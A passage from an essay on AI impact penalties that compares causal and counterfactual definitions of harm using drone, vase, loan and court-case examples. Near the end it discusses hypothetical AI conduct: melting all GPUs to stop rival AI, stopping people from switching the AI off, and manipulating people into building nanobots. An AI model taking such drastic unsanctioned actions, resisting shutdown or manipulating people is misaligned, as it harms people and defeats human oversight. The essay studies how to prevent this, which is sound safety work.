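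Its example of pre-emption is a lender who refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman, without checking her credit, which is bad. If she had been a man, the lender would have checked her credit and refused the loan anyway, so a plain comparison suggests that her gender made no difference. The test for actual cause holds fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. A man who had not failed one would have got the loan, so her gender caused the refusal. Her bad credit did not cause it, because better credit would not have got her the loan under the same test.

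If an AI smashes a vase that was about to fall and break, the blow pre-empts the fall. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) notes that an effect may still occur when the action that caused it is replaced with a no-op, because a later action can then bring it about. A penalty of 0 therefore does not show that the AI caused no harm.

Overdetermination is harder to deal with. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) measures how much one agent restricts another's possible movements. If two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a stationary third agent, each scores 0 because the other would hit the third agent anyway. The same problem arises when several AIs pollute a lake at once. The paper recommends a measure of group responsibility for such cases.

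### The drone and the refugee camp

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern describe a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a camp. One of two neighboring camps holds civilian refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The drone cannot clearly identify its target. It considers only the refugees' expected welfare, so it drops the bomb, which kills the refugees. They would have died anyway, but intuitively the drone harmed them.

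The drone chose to bomb because bombing could only improve the refugees' prospects. If the target was the rebel camp, bombing it would save them, and if it was the refugee camp, they would have died even without the bomb. This reasoning applies even if the drone was 99% sure that it was aiming at the refugees.

Beckers and colleagues set two conditions for harm. The outcome must be worse for the person than a default level of welfare, which depends on the situation. The action must also have caused this outcome when some alternative would have led to a better one. They test for causation with a definition by Halpern that works like the test in the loan example. It changes the action while holding some of the other facts as they actually were, and checks whether the outcome changes.

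They apply the test to a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. Without the heart attack he would still have died, so a plain comparison finds no harm. But the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

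The same steps apply to the drone, using two equations:

- The refugees die if the bomb kills them or the rebels kill them.
- The rebels kill them if they attack while the refugees are still alive.

Without the bomb, the rebels would have killed the refugees, so a plain comparison of outcomes shows no difference. But the rebels didn't actually kill anyone, and if we hold that fact fixed, the refugees would have survived without the bomb. The bomb therefore caused their deaths, and if the default is that they stay alive, the drone harmed them.

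This test does not settle cases of overdetermination. If two drones had bombed the refugees at the same moment, the refugees would still have died without either one of the bombs. Under Halpern's definition, the two bombings together are the cause, and each is only part of it. A designer would still have to decide how to divide the penalty.

#### Harm that prevents something worse

Beckers and colleagues also consider a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. It will crash in 8 seconds, but it is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take control. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, though less severely than the crash would have. Under their definition, the car harmed Bob, because the comparison holds fixed the fact that he did not hit the stationary car. Given that fact, he would have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the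 fence.

The definition of strict harm adds a third condition, that the alternative would not have left the person worse off. The car meets the definition of harm but not of strict harm, so its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. That defence doesn't apply to the drone, because doing nothing would have been no worse for the refugees than the bomb.

Bob disagrees with the manufacturer because he believes he could have swerved around the obstacle without injury if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as an option and Bob is right, then the car did strictly harm him. The inaction baselines cannot represent his complaint, since they compare the car's action only with doing nothing. With a losses-only measure, they would give no penalty for steering into the fence, whether or not a better option existed.

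### Harm measured against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a definition that is closer to an impact penalty:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

Here U(actual) is the person's welfare after the action, and U(default) is what it would have been after a chosen default action. The expected value averages over what might have happened to this person, given what did happen. If the default is to do nothing, this is a losses-only inaction penalty measured in human welfare.

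The definition can distinguish between actions that have the same average result. Suppose half the people with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. 80% of patients survive under either treatment. The first treatment scores 0 for harm, and the second, which kills some patients, scores 0.1.

That score is half the share of patients who die from the treatment, because the formula leaves out those who would have died of the disease anyway. A causal definition would count the full 20%, provided the model records what each patient died of.

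Richens and colleagues recognize that comparing what happened with what would have happened without the action fails in cases of pre-emption. In one of their examples, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. They suggest measuring the direct harm, which leaves out the effect of Alice's theft on what Eve does. They therefore compare what happened with a world where Alice doesn't steal the clubs and Eve, as in reality, doesn't either. Bob keeps his clubs in that world, so Alice harmed him.

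Richens and colleagues recommend direct harm only in some cases. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who has no other way to help, shoots him to spare him the pain. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only when she stole from him. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and the total effect for the shooting. In their view, whether Alice harmed Bob depends on which kind of harm is meant.

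Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result, and they want a more principled way to choose. They also object to default actions. If a doctor gives the standard treatment and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient. But if the standard treatment is also the default action, the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the right default for this question is no treatment.

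#### When a causal definition blames a bystander

Richens and colleagues argue that the causal definition of harm is too broad. In their example, an officer watches a soldier drowning within sight of two enemy snipers. The first sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have saved him, so the definition counts the officer as having harmed him.

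The same problem would affect an AI beside a conveyor belt. Smashing a vase counts as harm only if the default is that the vase is whole. With that default, leaving the vase on the belt to break also counts as harm, because the AI could have saved it by lifting it off. An AI penalized this way would have a reason to rescue every vase it could reach, which is the interference that Krakovna and colleagues were trying to prevent.

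The choice of default welfare level can sometimes avoid this result. Beckers and colleagues compare a waiter in the United States, who can expect a tip, with one in a European country where tips are not customary. If a customer leaves no tip, only the American waiter has been harmed. But the choice of default cannot distinguish smashing a vase from letting it fall, because the vase ends up broken either way.

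A designer could still compare the AI's action only with doing nothing, as the inaction baselines do, and borrow just the idea of holding other agents' actions fixed. Measuring direct harm with a no-op as the default does this. An AI that stands by then receives no penalty, because its action is the default.

#### How each method scores the drone

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the rebels would have attacked ten steps after the bomb fell. The table gives the penalty for bombing the refugees as a share of the penalty for killing people whom nobody else threatened. The figures are derived from the published definitions.

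| Method | Share of a new harm |
|---|---|
| Initial state, above doing nothing | 9.6% |
| Initial inaction | 9.6% |
| Stepwise inaction, one step | 100% |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 9.6% |
| Richens and colleagues, total harm | 0% |
| Richens and colleagues, direct harm | 100% |
| Beckers and colleagues | 100% |

The one-step comparison gives the full penalty because the drone could have saved the refugees one step later by bombing the rebels, just as an AI can still lift a vase off the belt. The total harm is 0 because the outcome records only whether the refugees die. If it also recorded when they die, the ten lost steps would count as harm.

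For the last row, the definition must give an amount of harm as well as a yes or no. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers and colleagues, 2022) provides one. As Richens and colleagues state it, the harm is the person's welfare in the better outcome, capped at the default level, minus their actual welfare. If being alive is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0, the drone's harm to each refugee is 1, however soon the rebels would have attacked. *Quantifying Harm* warns that simply adding up the expected harm to each person can give inappropriate answers.

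The choice of score would affect the drone's decision. Suppose the drone maximizes the refugees' welfare minus the harm it does them, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let p be the chance that its target is the rebel camp, and h the harm score for killing the refugees. Doing nothing is worth 0, because the refugees die, and bombing is worth p − h(1 − p). With h = 0, the drone bombs if p is above zero. With h = 0.096, it bombs if p is above about 9%, and with h = 1, only if p is above 50%.

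However, direct harm has a serious weakness in that it can miss harm an AI causes by manipulating people. In Coercing Impact, the AI's words do damage only through the people who build the nanobots. If the comparison holds those people's actions fixed, they build the nanobots even if the AI says nothing, so the direct harm is 0. This brings back one side of Turner's dilemma, even though the same method penalizes the drone.

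A designer could calculate both total and direct harm and use the larger figure. This would penalize both the drone and the manipulator, but still not standing by. It would also penalize Alice for shooting Bob to spare him from torture, and the car for steering into the fence. Neither group of researchers proposes this rule.

A causal definition would also be hard to compute at every step. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether an action caused harm is intractable in general, but they expect most practical models to have only a few variables. Richens and colleagues doubt this because even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes.

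It would not free the designer from choosing a baseline either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) discusses both kinds of definition, and its measure of causal harm compares a decision with a baseline decision that had a harmless outcome. Doing nothing would not qualify as that baseline in the drone's case, because harm would still have occurred.

### Deaths brought forward

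Courts have faced the same question when someone negligently kills a person who was about to die. In the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co.* (1932), a 14-year-old boy sitting on a girder about nineteen feet above the floor of a bridge lost his balance. He grabbed an electric wire to save himself and died from the shock. The wires normally carried no current during the day, but this one was live.

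The court rejected the power company's argument that it owed no duty of care to a boy who had no right to be on the girder. Boys had played there for years, and the company's foreman had once complained about them to the city marshal, so a jury could find that the company knew about them. The company also knew that the wires might become live at any time. The court held that the company could not wait for that to happen before taking precautions, and refused to end the case without a jury's verdict.

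The boy's fall affected the amount of damages. Casebriefs' *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co*, a summary for law students, says that a jury must decide whether any damages are due when the victim would have died or suffered serious injury anyway. If the fall would have killed the boy, the company shortened his life by too little to justify money damages.

This is close to how the inaction baselines work. A fall of nineteen feet takes about 1.1 seconds. With one-second time steps and γ = 0.99, an inaction baseline would penalize killing the falling boy about 1% as much as killing a boy who was sitting safely.

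But damages compensate for a loss, so it makes sense to ask how much the victim had left to lose, while a penalty is meant to guide the AI's next action. The company had to arrange its wires before anyone fell, and the same wires endangered every other boy on the bridge, so it still had a reason to make them safe. An AI that acts when it can see someone falling could foresee the discount and would have little reason to take care.

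The case also differs from the drone case because no other wrongdoer was about to kill the boy. If we excuse the drone because the rebels planned to kill the refugees, nobody is responsible for the refugees' deaths, since the rebels never killed them.

Turner mentions that an AI could give a patient a cure for cancer that also kills the patient at the moment the cancer would have. The initial inaction baseline does not penalize this death, because the patient is dead by then in the baseline too. Turner was unsure whether to call this offsetting, since he doubted that one could cleanly separate an action's later effects. Halpern's test separates them in this case by holding fixed the fact that the cancer did not kill the patient. Given that fact, the patient would have lived if the cure had contained no poison.

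### Should an AI intervene?

Schimpf and Fluri make the opposite complaint, that impact penalties may stop an AI from preventing harm by others. They argue that the first highly capable AI with the right goals might have to stop people from building one with the wrong goals, for example by melting all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. A method that blocked every high-impact action would block this one too.

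Designers could reward particular interventions, but Schimpf and Fluri think listing them all in advance is infeasible. They accept that their argument depends on using AI to protect people from other AI. The alternative they give is to ban progress on AI research and not build such systems.

The complaint is strongest when the penalty counts all changes, because even a harmless rescue can then be penalized. A penalty that counts only losses permits the rescue but gives the AI no reason to attempt it. Either rule would penalize melting the chips, because that destroys something that would still have existed for a while.

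Allowing more interventions also has risks. Schimpf and Fluri note that some versions of relative reachability would permit good high-impact actions but could also permit the AI to stop people from switching it off. In both cases, the AI prevents something that would have happened by default, and the penalty does not depend on whether people wanted it to happen.

This argument works best for an AI whose goals people already trust, which is the kind that least needs an impact penalty. The hypothesis that the penalty would switch off if the default outcome were already ruinous concerns an AI with an unsafe task reward. If people can't trust an AI's goals, they also have little reason to trust its judgement about when to melt the world's computer chips.

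Turner separates two purposes for impact measures, which helps explain the disagreement. The first is to keep an AI from gaining too much power, which he thinks may be possible without telling the AI what people value. The second is to prevent harmful side effects more generally. He believes a complete solution to this would need information about human values, for example to weigh harm to a cat against harm to a pigeon. Deciding when to intervene in someone else's harmful plan needs at least as much information.

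A commenter on Schimpf and Fluri's post suggests starting with a strict penalty and relaxing it as the AI learns, or asking people to approve high-impact actions. Approval would work only if people could understand both what the action would do and what would happen without it.
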